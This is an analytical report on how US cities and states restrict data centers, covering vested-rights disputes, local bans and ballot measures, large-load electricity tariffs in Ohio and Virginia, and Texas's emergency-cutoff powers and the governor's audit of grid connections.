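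The amendment could matter more for Trenton's next data center. The city has been planning to annex 600 acres for another Amazon Web Services site, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026). Two neighboring townships objected in August, which forced a public hearing before the county commission decides, according to WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026). If the city annexes the land, the charter's 25 MW cap will apply there, and a developer without approvals will have no vested right to exceed it. Without annexation, the company could still try to build there under township or county rules.

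### Projects caught halfway

Many developers are in a weaker position than Prologis because they had applied for approval but had not received it when the rules changed.

| Project | Position when the rules changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Approved and under construction | Construction continues during the lawsuit |
| Bethlehem, Pennsylvania | Plans submitted but not approved | City approved the plans under the old rules |
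| Urbana, Ohio | Site plan submitted; zoning allowed data centers | City denied the plan; developer sued |
| Gibraltar, Michigan | Application submitted; zoning allowed data centers | Review stopped; developer sued |

Bethlehem's planning commission approved its project 5-0 on November 12, a month after the city adopted stricter zoning. The chairman said the commission had to judge the application by the old ordinance because the developers had submitted it before the change. Pennsylvania law protects pending applications, so stricter rules there cover a project only if the city adopts them before the developer applies.

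Urbana annexed land for a project by the developer Thor Equities, rezoned it for manufacturing and amended the city code in April 2025 to permit data centers, according to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project*. Thor says it invested $19.6 million relying on those decisions. It submitted a site plan in February 2026, but the council adopted a 12-month pause the next month (WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026)). The 1960 Ohio precedent helps Thor on timing, but the city could answer that a site plan is not a building permit, and that by rezoning the land it did not promise to approve any particular building.

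The Gibraltar developer, Raeden, has the hardest case of the three. WXYZ, a Detroit station, reports that Raeden wants the city to review its 100 MW application under the existing code instead of applying a one-year moratorium. Raeden applied before the council voted for the moratorium in March, but its contract to buy the land depends on approval of the data center, according to Planet Detroit. Michigan courts have traditionally required both a permit and substantial construction before rights vest, and Raeden has neither. A company that holds only an option on land and a place in the utility's queue is even more exposed to a moratorium.

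### San Marcos bans data centers in advance

San Marcos, a city between Austin and San Antonio, avoided the vested-rights problem by acting early. On June 16, 2026, the city council voted 4-3 to define data centers in its zoning code and prohibit them in every district (Ma 2026, *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control*). The ban is easier to undo than Trenton's because a later council could lift it by an ordinary vote.

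The San Marcos ban has probably stopped very little compute so far. No data center proposals were pending inside the city, according to The Real Deal's *San Marcos banned data centers. Can the ban survive imminent legal challenges?* (2026). At least two were pending nearby in unincorporated parts of Hays County, where the city's zoning doesn't apply. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, and the most the Hays County commissioners could do was pass a nonbinding resolution calling for a pause.

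Two other Texas counties abandoned binding moratoriums. Hill County rescinded its moratorium after a developer sued for $100 million. Hood County's commissioners dropped theirs after state senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican who chairs the Senate's local government committee, asked the attorney general whether counties had the authority to impose them. San Marcos has a stronger legal position than the counties because it is one of 352 "home rule" cities in Texas, which can write their own zoning codes and generally have any power that state law does not deny them.

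Bettencourt told Ma that he planned to challenge San Marcos as well, citing two state laws. House Bill 2559, from 2025, restricts indefinite moratoriums on certain types of development. A 2023 law, which critics named the "Death Star" law, bars local rules that contradict state law. Neither law clearly applies to the ban. A moratorium suspends approvals for a use that the code allows, whereas San Marcos changed the code itself, although a judge might decide that a permanent ban amounts to an indefinite moratorium. Under the 2023 law, Bettencourt would need to identify a state law that the ban contradicts, because Texas expressly gives cities the power to zone. It is unclear whether he has filed a challenge since.

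### Will states override their cities?

A state can remove any doubt by passing a new law, as Texas did for another unpopular industry. In 2014, voters in Denton banned hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. The legislature responded in May 2015 with a law that reserved most oil and gas regulation for the state, and Denton repealed its ban the next month.

Christian Britschgi, who writes about land use for the libertarian magazine Reason, argued in September 2026 that states are unlikely to override local limits on data centers as they have for housing. States have overridden housing limits because state lawmakers tend to favor growth more than the neighbors of a new building do. With data centers, Britschgi argues, state politicians share the local hostility, and a growing number of governors have issued orders restricting projects. He thinks the industry has more support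 in Washington.

Events in Texas mostly support him so far. *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reports that politicians of both parties have called for limits on data centers' use of water and power, but disagreements among state leaders have stalled new rules. The same disagreements may also keep the legislature from protecting data centers. His view won't be properly tested until the next regular session begins in January 2027, since Denton's ban lasted only until the first session after the vote.

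His argument is weaker for places that already have little power. Texas defeated Hill County's moratorium with a lawsuit and Hood County's with a request for a legal opinion, without needing a new law.

Oregon has restricted data centers over the objections of a city that wants them. Governor Tina Kotek paused data center permits statewide, and the city council of Umatilla responded in October 2026 by declaring a state of emergency, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Umatilla has more than 20 data center projects operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total, and its city manager said the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk. Oregon law lets cities declare an emergency over financial loss. The declaration asked Kotek to reconsider and authorized the city manager to pursue legal remedies, but it did not lift the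 pause. Heatmap knew of no earlier case of a municipality threatening legal action over a statewide pause on data centers.

### Utah's Stratos project

The clearest case of a state helping a data center past local opposition is Stratos, a proposed complex in Box Elder County, Utah. O'Leary Digital, co-founded by the television investor Kevin O'Leary, is developing it with the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), the state body that can take over local land-use authority. The first phase would have 1.5 GW of generating capacity, and the developers have said the total could eventually reach 9 GW, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. Nine gigawatts would be nearly half the combined capacity of the AI data centers Epoch AI has counted.

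MIDA, a state authority, advanced the Stratos project over strong objections from residents, but with the formal consent of their elected county commissioners. Carlisle (2026) found in *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* that a MIDA employee emailed the commissioners on March 26, 2026, and that they held two meetings about the project before the public heard of it. In May they approved two resolutions that let the project proceed. Commissioner Lee Perry later said they'd had limited ability to block it, because the county had no data center rules and had never zoned much of its unincorporated land, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. The county also had no ban for the state to preempt.

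Opponents have won some concessions but have not stopped the project. In June the developers agreed to shrink it considerably, according to Sandor (2026), *O'Leary agrees to dramatically reduce Stratos Project data center footprint*. Perry and another commissioner lost their primaries that month, partly because of the controversy. Residents also tried to force a referendum on the two resolutions, but the county halted the effort. Their challenge to that decision was one of three lawsuits pending in October.

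On December 2 the commissioners banned data centers of 10 MW or more in unincorporated areas and zoned the previously unzoned land. Stratos is exempt. As in Trenton, the local government allowed the first large project and then adopted a rule that could stop the next one.

The political reaction may discourage Utah from using MIDA in this way again. Governor Spencer Cox called the approval process "not good" and asked for changes to the agency, including a bigger role for his own office, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder data center process was 'not good,' Gov. Cox says* (2026). This fits Britschgi's view that state politicians now think siding with data centers hurts them politically. The reaction does not help Box Elder County with Stratos, which is still moving ahead.

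### The November ballot measures

Trenton's measure was one of 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, 2026. Giella reports, citing a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections, that voters favored limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped projects.

Those results overstate the legal effect, since a measure that only expresses opposition may not bind anyone. They are also a poor sample of national opinion, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where people have already organized against a project. Still, the results were very consistent and agree with the polls. According to Reason, surveys in 2025 found that most people had no interest in data centers and the rest were evenly split, while surveys a year later found large majorities against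 having one in their community.

Local councils have also been passing bans without a public vote. Bayonne, New Jersey, adopted one in August, after more than 30 other municipalities in the state had done so, according to *Bayonne says no to new data centers* (Brodner, 2026). A ban may only move a project to a neighboring town, but Aton points out that differing local rules add time and expense to projects, and that companies find it much harder to lobby hundreds of local governments than a few legislatures.

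Such quick changes are a problem for developers too. Trenton and Urbana both rewrote their codes in 2025 to allow data centers, and within about a year one had an 80% vote against large ones and the other had a moratorium. A developer with a supportive council now has a strong reason to get its permits and start building before the politics change, which leaves residents less time to object.

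## Electricity contracts for data centers in Ohio and Virginia

A developer that has the local council's approval still needs a contract with the utility, and the state utility commission approves the terms. The commission seldom refuses a customer, but it can decide how much capacity the customer must pay for, for how many years, and how much security it must post. A developer with no tenant and little money may be unable to accept these terms. Rules of this kind that apply only to very large customers are called large-load tariffs.

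Commissions adopt them because a utility has to build for demand before it appears. If a data center reserves 500 MW and ends up using 200, the utility still recovers the cost of the new lines over several decades, and other customers pay more. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, made this argument when it proposed special terms for data centers in 2024, Utility Dive reported.

In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing new service agreements with data centers in central Ohio, where the contracts it had already signed would more than double demand by 2030. Over 50 customers then asked for another 30,000 MW, compared with a peak of 8,000 to 10,500 MW for all of AEP's Ohio customers together. Ohio's utility commission rejected objections to the halt, which lasted more than two years, much longer than New York's pause is supposed to last.

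### Ohio's terms

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved the tariff 5-0 on July 9, 2025, according to its minutes (PUCO, 2025). The full order is available in a later filing to Florida's regulators by Walmart, a party to the Ohio case (Walmart, 2025).

The tariff covers new data centers above 25 MW and existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW. AEP combines the load of all buildings at a single location, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a campus. Each customer reserves capacity and pays every month for a minimum share of it, even if it uses less. That share rises with the customer's size, from 60% at 25 MW to a cap of 85% at about 117 MW.

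The contract lasts eight years after a ramp-up period of up to four years. During the ramp-up, the customer must reserve at least 50% of its final capacity in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth.

A company with a credit rating below A- from S&P or A3 from Moody's must provide either a guarantee from its parent company or collateral, in cash or a letter of credit, worth half its minimum charges under the contract. PUCO relaxed this slightly by letting a financial sponsor that also signs the contract meet the requirement.

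A customer can end its contract early once five years have passed since the ramp-up ended, for a fee equal to three years of minimum charges. Only three years of the contract remain at that point, so leaving then saves the customer nothing on minimum charges. The customer can transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, but not at a profit.

### The bill for a half-used site

Suppose a data center reserves 100 MW and its demand never exceeds 50 MW. For contracts above 75 MW, the tariff's formula is:

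minimum billed demand = 57.5 MW + (reserved capacity − 75 MW), up to 85% of reserved capacity

That comes to 82.5 MW. The order doesn't list AEP's prices, but a calculation by a witness for the Data Center Coalition, the industry group, implies a rough figure for transmission. The witness estimated that 6,407 MW of data centers paying a 60% minimum for eight years would bring in $2.097 billion in present value:

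$2.097 billion / (6,407 MW × 0.60 × 8 years) ≈ $68,000 per MW per year

The true charge must be higher, since present value discounts later payments. At $68,000, the site's minimum annual transmission bill would be:

| Rule | Demand AEP bills for | Annual charge |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 50 MW | $3.4 million |
| AEP's earlier 60% minimum | 60 MW | $4.1 million |
| The 2025 tariff | 82.5 MW | $5.6 million |

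Whatever the true price, the minimum makes this customer pay 65% more than if AEP billed only for what it used. (Vorys, a law firm, puts the earlier minimum at 65%, but AEP gives 60% in its forecasting document.) The customer pays separately for the electricity itself. Ohio customers can buy it from competing suppliers, and that part of the bill falls when they use less. A company with weak credit would also have to post at least $22 million in collateral, or half of the transmission charges for the eight years after the ramp-up.

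### Why the queue shrank

After AEP lifted its halt, requests fell from 30,000 MW to about 13,000 MW when the waiting developers had to pay for an engineering study, and to 5,642 MW when they had to sign contracts, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). An AEP official told Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, that the rules were meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers."

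About 70% of the fall came at the first step, which required a developer to show that it owned, leased or had an option on the land, and to pay a nonrefundable fee of $10,000 to $100,000. Anyone seriously planning a large data center would pay that, so most of the 17,000 MW that disappeared at this point was probably speculative, or duplicated requests that developers had made to other utilities for the same project. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies also thought the tariff was removing such requests, according to S&P Global.

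The second step is harder to interpret. About 7,400 MW more dropped out after AEP presented its service plans and the financial obligations. Some of those developers may have had no tenant or financing. Others may have had real projects but disliked the terms or found faster service elsewhere. If every serious developer paid for a study, the contract terms drove away at most 7,400 MW of real demand, and probably much less. But a few serious developers may have left before that stage because they had already read the terms.

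The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the fall is partly illusory, because AEP publicized the 30 GW figure but never used it as a planning forecast. An AEP document supports this. Before the tariff, the company started with about 35 GW of requests, kept only those from customers who had land and were ready to sign, and cut the remaining total to 60% of its size before giving its forecast to PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

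The manufacturers also think the newer forecasts are too high. In September 2025 AEP (2025) told PJM to expect 11.1 GW, 85% of the 13 GW for which developers had requested studies. Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast* reports that the manufacturers' association considers AEP's numbers at least 3.3 GW too high. An inflated forecast can lead PJM to buy too much generating capacity, leaving households and factories to pay for capacity meant for data centers that don't exist, which the tariff was supposed to prevent. The later drop to 5,642 MW suggests the manufacturers were at least partly right.

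Companies still signed contracts on the stricter terms, adding 46% to the 12,219 MW that AEP had signed before the tariff. The total is now nearly 18 GW, not far below the 19.6 GW of AI data centers that Epoch AI has counted. However, AEP expects the full amount to take until 2035 to come online, and not all of it will run AI. As with zoning, the largest commitments came before the rule, and these older contracts, about two-thirds of the total, stay on the earlier terms.

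### Virginia's separate rate class

Dominion Energy is the main utility in Virginia. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), issued on November 25, puts Dominion's largest steady users into a new rate class called GS-5, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Data centers above 25 MW | Any customer of 25 MW or more whose average use is at least 75% of its peak |
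| Minimum payment | 60% to 85% of reserved capacity | 85% for transmission and distribution, 60% for generation |
| Contract | Up to 4 years of ramp-up, then 8 years | 14 years, including up to 4 of ramp-up |
| Collateral | Half of minimum charges; none with a strong credit rating | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for good credit |
| Leaving early | Three years' minimum charges, after five years at full capacity | All minimum charges for the remaining years |
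| Giving up capacity | 25%, if another data center takes it | 20% free, and 30% more if another customer takes it, with three years' notice |

Virginia's terms are tougher than Ohio's in most respects. The developer of a 100 MW data center would have to post $150 million in collateral if it lacked good credit, and even the financially strongest company would have to post $45 million, though Dominion releases a fourteenth of the collateral each year. Virginia has a minimum charge for generation because Dominion builds power plants as well as power lines. The charge generally applies even to new customers that buy from a competing supplier, since Dominion has to be ready to serve them if they return.

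The commission had evidence that other customers were already paying some of the cost of serving the customers who will make up GS-5. Dominion earned a 6.28% return on that group in 2024, according to its cost study, and 20.75% on the large customers who will stay in the older class. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01% and 22.41%. The commission noted that Virginia sets transmission rates with a different method, so the transmission figures are only a rough guide. It ordered Dominion to propose other ways of dividing the costs.

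It also limited how much data center spending Dominion could charge for in advance. The 2026 and 2027 rates cover only spending backed by signed service agreements and by signed or pending letters authorizing construction. Dominion can recover more later if more customers arrive.

The Virginia order applies to data centers that are already running, unlike a zoning change. The minimum charges will apply to most GS-5 customers that joined Dominion's system since 2016, although those customers can lower their reserved capacity once without penalty before the class begins. The 14-year contract and the collateral apply only to customers that sign and first take service in 2027 or later, which gave developers 13 months to qualify for the old terms.

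Consumer groups wanted the commission to do more, and sooner. The order raised a typical household's base rates by $11.24 a month in 2026, a year before the new class begins. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) complains that the commission left who pays for new power plants to be decided in Dominion's 2027 rate case. This is a serious gap, because new plants could cost far more than the lines to any one site. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025) is more positive, welcoming the "much stronger financial requirements" for the largest users.

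### Changes in 2026

In 2026 Ohio closed off another way data centers could raise other customers' bills. An AEP customer can drop its private supplier and return to AEP's default service, for which the utility buys electricity at auction. If a data center using hundreds of megawatts did that suddenly, the price could rise for everyone on the default rate. PUCO now requires data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning. AEP must then buy their electricity separately and charge them the full cost.

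Virginia's order required Dominion to submit for formal review, by February 2, 2026, its process for connecting large customers. The commission encouraged Dominion to consider faster connections for projects that are ready to build, close to a power plant or able to cut their electricity use when supply is short. Faster connections could influence developers more than the price does.

In January 2026, two members of the Trump cabinet and 13 governors from the PJM region asked state commissions to assign the cost of new generating capacity to data centers, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). McGuireWoods also reports that Delaware's commission paused all large connections until the utility there had a large-load tariff. Texas is writing its own connection rules.

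### Do the tariffs discriminate?

Technology companies and Ohio's manufacturers argued that a utility shouldn't charge customers differently because of their line of business. In October 2024, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the manufacturers' energy group and others proposed a rival settlement, according to PUCO (2025). It would have covered every new customer above 50 MW, but only where AEP could prove that its lines were short of capacity. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for households, opposed the proposal. Its *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says the settlement would have shifted more costs onto residential bills.

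PUCO answered that Ohio law forbids only discrimination without a reasonable basis. It pointed out that data centers account for 4,000 of the 4,400 MW of new demand already under contract in central Ohio. Data centers also run almost constantly, so they can't easily move their use away from peak hours. A breakthrough in chip efficiency or a fall in demand for AI could hit all of them at once, whereas AEP's other large customers are in many different industries. PUCO added that a data center with accurate forecasts of its needs should pay the same rates as any other large customer.

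The argument about shared risk is the strongest of these, because a utility can absorb the loss of one factory much more easily than the loss of half its new demand. The argument about constant use is weaker, since some factories also run day and night. PUCO's position is weakest outside central Ohio, where witnesses for AEP and its allies agreed that some lines had spare capacity. AEP replied that problems in one part of the grid spread to others. This dispute affects a fairly small part of the new demand, because only 800 MW of the 5,642 MW is outside central Ohio, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

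The industry also said the minimum was higher than necessary. Its witness compared the $2.097 billion from a 60% minimum with the $1.2 billion that one new high-voltage line would cost customers over 40 years. AEP objected that it might need three lines. At the same price, three lines would cost $3.6 billion, more than the roughly $3 billion that even an 85% minimum would bring in over eight years. So the case for the higher minimum depends largely on how many lines AEP has to build, which neither side could know.

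The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) can protect only the customers it regulates. Wholesale suppliers to municipal utilities and cooperatives warned that they could still have to pay for unused lines. PUCO replied that this was outside its authority because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) governs wholesale transmission charges.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court. In its *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025), the association's president accuses PUCO of setting a precedent that could be used against factories. The case was still pending in March 2026, when the Consumers' Counsel filed a brief defending the tariff, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). Even if PUCO loses, it could probably adopt similar terms for all very large customers, as the technology companies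 proposed.

This objection applies less to Virginia because GS-5 never mentions data centers. It defines the class by size and steadiness of use, which the commission found to be a reasonable way to group customers by the costs they cause. Most customers in the class will be data centers, but a factory that runs around the clock could also qualify.

### What pricing does to AI companies

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that energy made up 2% to 6% of the cost of developing the leading models it studied, compared with 15% to 22% for server components other than the AI chips and 9% to 13% for the equipment that links servers. Chips and staff accounted for most of the rest.

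Leaving out staff makes electricity's share somewhat larger. Assume that a 100 MW site costs $4 billion to build and fill with chips, that the owner spreads this over five years, and that electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour. These are round numbers, but they give the right scale:

- Building and chips: $4 billion / 5 = $800 million a year
- Electricity at full use: 100 MW × 8,760 hours × $70 ≈ $61 million a year

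Electricity is then about 7% of the total. The extra $2.2 million that the half-used site pays under Ohio's minimum is roughly 0.3% of its annual cost. A company such as Google or Microsoft would hardly notice the increase, and may even benefit if the tariff removes less serious developers from the queue ahead of it. The terms are harder on smaller firms that borrow to build and have weak credit.

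The large companies still had reasons to oppose the tariff. Amazon's witness told PUCO that data centers plan their power needs for the worst case, such as cooling on the hottest days, and normally use less. Their designs may also change a lot in ten years. A company that must pay for 85% of the capacity it reserves will probably reserve less, which could limit how quickly it expands later.

A commission can't raise electricity prices enough to stop AI companies from building. Electricity would have to cost about eight times as much to increase the total cost of the 100 MW site by half. Commissions must set just and reasonable rates, which in practice ties rates to the cost of service, and no utility's costs would justify a price that high. Neither commission was trying to discourage AI, and PUCO wrote that Ohio was "open and willing" to invest in lines for data centers that commit to paying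 their share.

Delay matters more to these companies than price. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a critique from a free-market think tank, says that a grid connection in AEP's territory takes four to five years, while an on-site gas turbine takes 12 to 18 months. It argues that a company in a hurry may therefore pay more per megawatt-hour to generate its own power. If so, strict terms for grid power may lead the wealthiest developers to leave the grid, where a utility's minimum charges don't apply and the main obstacle is often an air permit.

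## Texas and the power to cut off large users in an emergency

Across most of its territory, Texas regulates both the terms on which data centers buy electricity and the high-voltage lines that deliver it. Ohio and Virginia can also set the terms of purchase, but federal regulators control many of the charges and rules for the high-voltage lines there. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, also lets the grid operator cut off data centers that are already running if the state runs short of power.

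### A grid mostly outside federal regulation

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit, runs a grid that meets about 90% of the state's electricity demand. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the grid's main links to neighboring grids on terms that kept ERCOT outside FERC's general authority. As a result, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), rather than FERC, sets ERCOT's transmission charges and decides how large customers connect to its lines. The PUC also oversees ERCOT.

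The Texas commission can therefore decide who pays for lines that data centers don't use, which Ohio's commission could not do for wholesale customers. But the usual division of authority applies in El Paso and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas, which belong to other grids, and ERCOT has had to follow federal reliability standards since Congress extended them to it in 2005.

### What a developer must do to connect

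Senate Bill 6 sets conditions for any new or expanded connection that would take a site above 75 MW, and the PUC can lower that threshold. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), a customer of this size must pay at least $100,000 for a first study, show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the land, and make a financial commitment toward the lines it needs. It must also tell the utility whether it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one.

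These conditions are weaker than they sound. For a 1 GW campus, the minimum study fee is $100 per megawatt. The disclosure rule covers only requests within Texas, so a developer also negotiating with a utility in Oklahoma doesn't have to disclose those talks.

Whether the law deters speculation depends more on the financial terms, which it left to the PUC. Under the commission's strict March 2026 draft, a developer that withdrew would have lost 80% of whatever security remained after the utility had covered its costs, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The final rules, adopted on September 18, dropped a nonrefundable connection fee and gave developers longer to start drawing power, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.

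It is too early to say whether the Texas queue will shrink as Ohio's did. The final rules came 15 months after the law, and requests kept growing in the meantime, from 438 GW in June 2026 to 474 GW in August. Municipal utilities and cooperatives can add their own requirements, which could give a city that owns its electric utility, such as San Marcos, another way to restrict data centers.

### Data centers beside existing power plants

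A developer may prefer to take electricity directly from a power plant that is already operating. This can leave the grid short of power, because one customer now takes output that used to supply the whole grid. Under Senate Bill 6, the plant's owner must notify ERCOT, which has 120 days to study the effects after receiving the information it needs. The PUC then has 60 days to approve the deal, deny it or attach conditions. If the PUC misses that deadline, the deal goes ahead.

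The review covers plants registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generators on September 1, 2025. It exempts some deals in which the data center's parent company already owned most of the plant. A developer that builds a new gas plant for its own data center doesn't need this approval, so the rule protects the existing power supply while still allowing on-site generation.

One of the first major tests came in July 2026, when the PUC considered a 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm of about the same size. By the earlier conversion, the data center could run about 52,000 to 104,000 of NVIDIA's current accelerators. It would be the second at the site, and the two would use about 525 MW together. The developer Crusoe and the company that plans to operate the site argued that requiring the second data center to shut down completely in an emergency would be disproportionate when the first is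 already required to.

The commission disagreed. Its order requires the data center to be able to cut its entire load within 30 minutes, if necessary by opening a breaker that physically disconnects it, according to Utility Dive. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable," and the owner gets no payment for the cut. The commissioners concluded that leaving one data center running while the other shut down would defeat the purpose of freeing the plant's output for the grid.

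### Who can order a cut

ERCOT starts an emergency cut by directing the local utility, which then makes the customer reduce its use or disconnects it. Senate Bill 6 gives the governor no part in that decision. The law and the PUC's orders under it create four kinds of cut, with different triggers.

| Kind of cut | Who is covered | When it applies | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use backup power or curtail | New or expanded sites above 75 MW that have substantial backup generation | Around a declared energy emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | "Reasonable notice" |
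| Blackout | Customers on high-voltage lines that connected after 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | When ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers | No fixed period; the utility confers with the customer if feasible |
| Condition of a power-plant deal | Data centers the PUC approves beside existing plants | Grid emergencies, as each PUC order specifies | 60 minutes when practicable, in the July order |
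| Paid reduction | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | When ERCOT expects an emergency | At least 24 hours |

The 24-hour notice applies only to the paid program, so a data center that hasn't volunteered for it has no right to a day's warning before a blackout.

The blackout rule provides the clearest power over sites already running. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's analysis, interprets the rule as covering all non-critical customers that connect to high-voltage lines after December 31, 2025, including those below the 75 MW threshold. The utility must have a plan and any necessary switching equipment in place before the customer connects, so it doesn't have to work out during a crisis how to disconnect a data center.

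Senate Bill 6's special blackout rule currently leaves out every data center that was running before 2026, so those data centers fall under the general blackout rules. ERCOT starts the blackout, and the PUC's system divides the cuts among utilities according to their past seasonal peaks, under the statute in Public.Law's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding*. Utilities normally carry out these cuts by switching off neighborhood circuits, which can miss a large customer with its own high-voltage connection. Senate Bill 6 was partly meant to make such customers share the cuts with households.

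A separate set of rules could keep a data center disconnected for longer. Many data centers switch to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. If several do so at once, the sudden fall in demand can destabilize the grid. ERCOT has counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which at least 100 MW of computing load dropped off this way. In July 2026 the PUC voted unanimously to require large computing sites to stay connected through such disturbances.

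If a site fails to do so, its owner normally gets time to investigate and fix the problem. But if ERCOT judges that the site poses an imminent risk to reliability, it can disconnect the site until the owner proves that it complies. Kenteel Engineering, quoted by Utility Dive, interprets the rules this way. Unlike a blackout, which ends when supply recovers, this kind of disconnection could last until a technical dispute is settled.

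The Data Center Coalition argued that the PUC had no authority to impose operating rules directly on retail customers, whom it said the legislature had deliberately left outside ERCOT's control. Industrial customers similarly objected that companies trading in the wholesale market have agreed to follow ERCOT's rules, while a customer that only buys electricity has not. A PUC lawyer replied that the commission didn't need explicit statutory authority because delegated authority was enough. A court may eventually have to decide. If it sided with the industry, ERCOT would lose its most open-ended power over data centers that are already operating.

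### What backup power does to a cut

A cut in grid electricity doesn't necessarily stop any computing. Under the first kind of order, the owner can start its generators instead of curtailing. A 100 MW data center with 100 MW of working backup can take its full load off the grid and keep every chip running, at least until the fuel runs low. Senate Bill 6 doesn't excuse the owner from emission limits, so the site's air permit may also limit how much the generators can run.

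The choice between backup and curtailment applies only to sites with substantial backup, which Butler Snow describes as enough to power at least half the site. As noted earlier, the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less than full backup. A 100 MW site with 40 MW of generators would not be subject to this first kind of order, but in a blackout it would lose at least 60 MW of its computing load. The emergency rules therefore affect computing most at the sites that spent least on generators.

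Owners can avoid this by installing more backup capacity. After the July order, Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, said that building beside a power plant in ERCOT "now essentially requires full backup capacity." He later called this an untested assumption. He suggested watching a pending application by Amazon and the power company Vistra for a campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. If owners do install more backup, the policy will make the grid more reliable but weaken the state's control over computing power.

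Even a data center with no backup power would lose little of its yearly operating time to an emergency cutoff. ERCOT's blackouts during the winter storm of February 2021, which led to much of Texas's later grid legislation, lasted about 70 hours, or 0.8% of a year. Developers also save the state of a training run at intervals, so an interrupted run can usually resume from the last saved point. A blackout would be more disruptive for a company serving customers from that site, unless it could move the work elsewhere.

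### Batch Zero and the governor's audit

Texas has delayed much more compute by holding up new connections. ERCOT used to study large customers one at a time, which made it hard to predict the effect of many connecting at once. In June 2026 the PUC approved a process for studying them in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. Data centers made up almost 90% of the 438 GW then in the queue (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). The queue was more than five times the grid's record demand, so most of it could not be built on any realistic timetable.

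ERCOT planned to tell applicants in August how it had classified their projects and to publish a transmission plan for the batch in fall 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). On August 3, four days before the classification deadline, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process. No project could move forward until the audit was complete.

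ERCOT had already planned to audit some proposals, but Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The audit covers about 300 data centers of 75 MW or more in Batch Zero. ERCOT is also reviewing the community impact of data centers and cryptocurrency sites of 25 MW or more, and it planned to survey more than 400 data centers in all (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

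ERCOT's target date for the audit report is December 10, 2026, a week before the PUC's December meeting. Because of the audit, ERCOT missed the August 7 classification deadline, for which the PUC granted an exception. In August an ERCOT official said the batch study would also miss its April 9, 2027, deadline and that ERCOT was still working out a new date.

Abbott's order also made projects that were nearly ready to open wait for the audit, although many local moratoriums exempt projects this far along. Seventeen large loads, most of them data centers, had passed every ERCOT check except the final approval to switch on. Their combined peak demand would reach about 6.6 GW over roughly five years, or a third of the capacity of the AI data centers that Epoch AI has counted.

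The energy research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load, about four times New York's entire queue, and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Some of those projects would have been late or failed anyway, so the audit's effect is probably smaller. Still, Texas, a state known for welcoming data centers, may have delayed more compute without a new law than New York did with its moratorium.

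Part of the wider pause has ended. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that state environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by November 18. But an environmental permit doesn't give a project a grid connection.

### Could Texas use these powers for another purpose?

The audit already covers more than grid reliability. Abbott told regulators to ask each project about its tax breaks, water supply, noise, effects on neighbors and ownership, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). A project that fails to meet the regulators' requirements won't get a grid connection. None of the listed questions concerns what the chips will compute, but the audit shows that a governor can use the connection process to pursue aims other than reliability.

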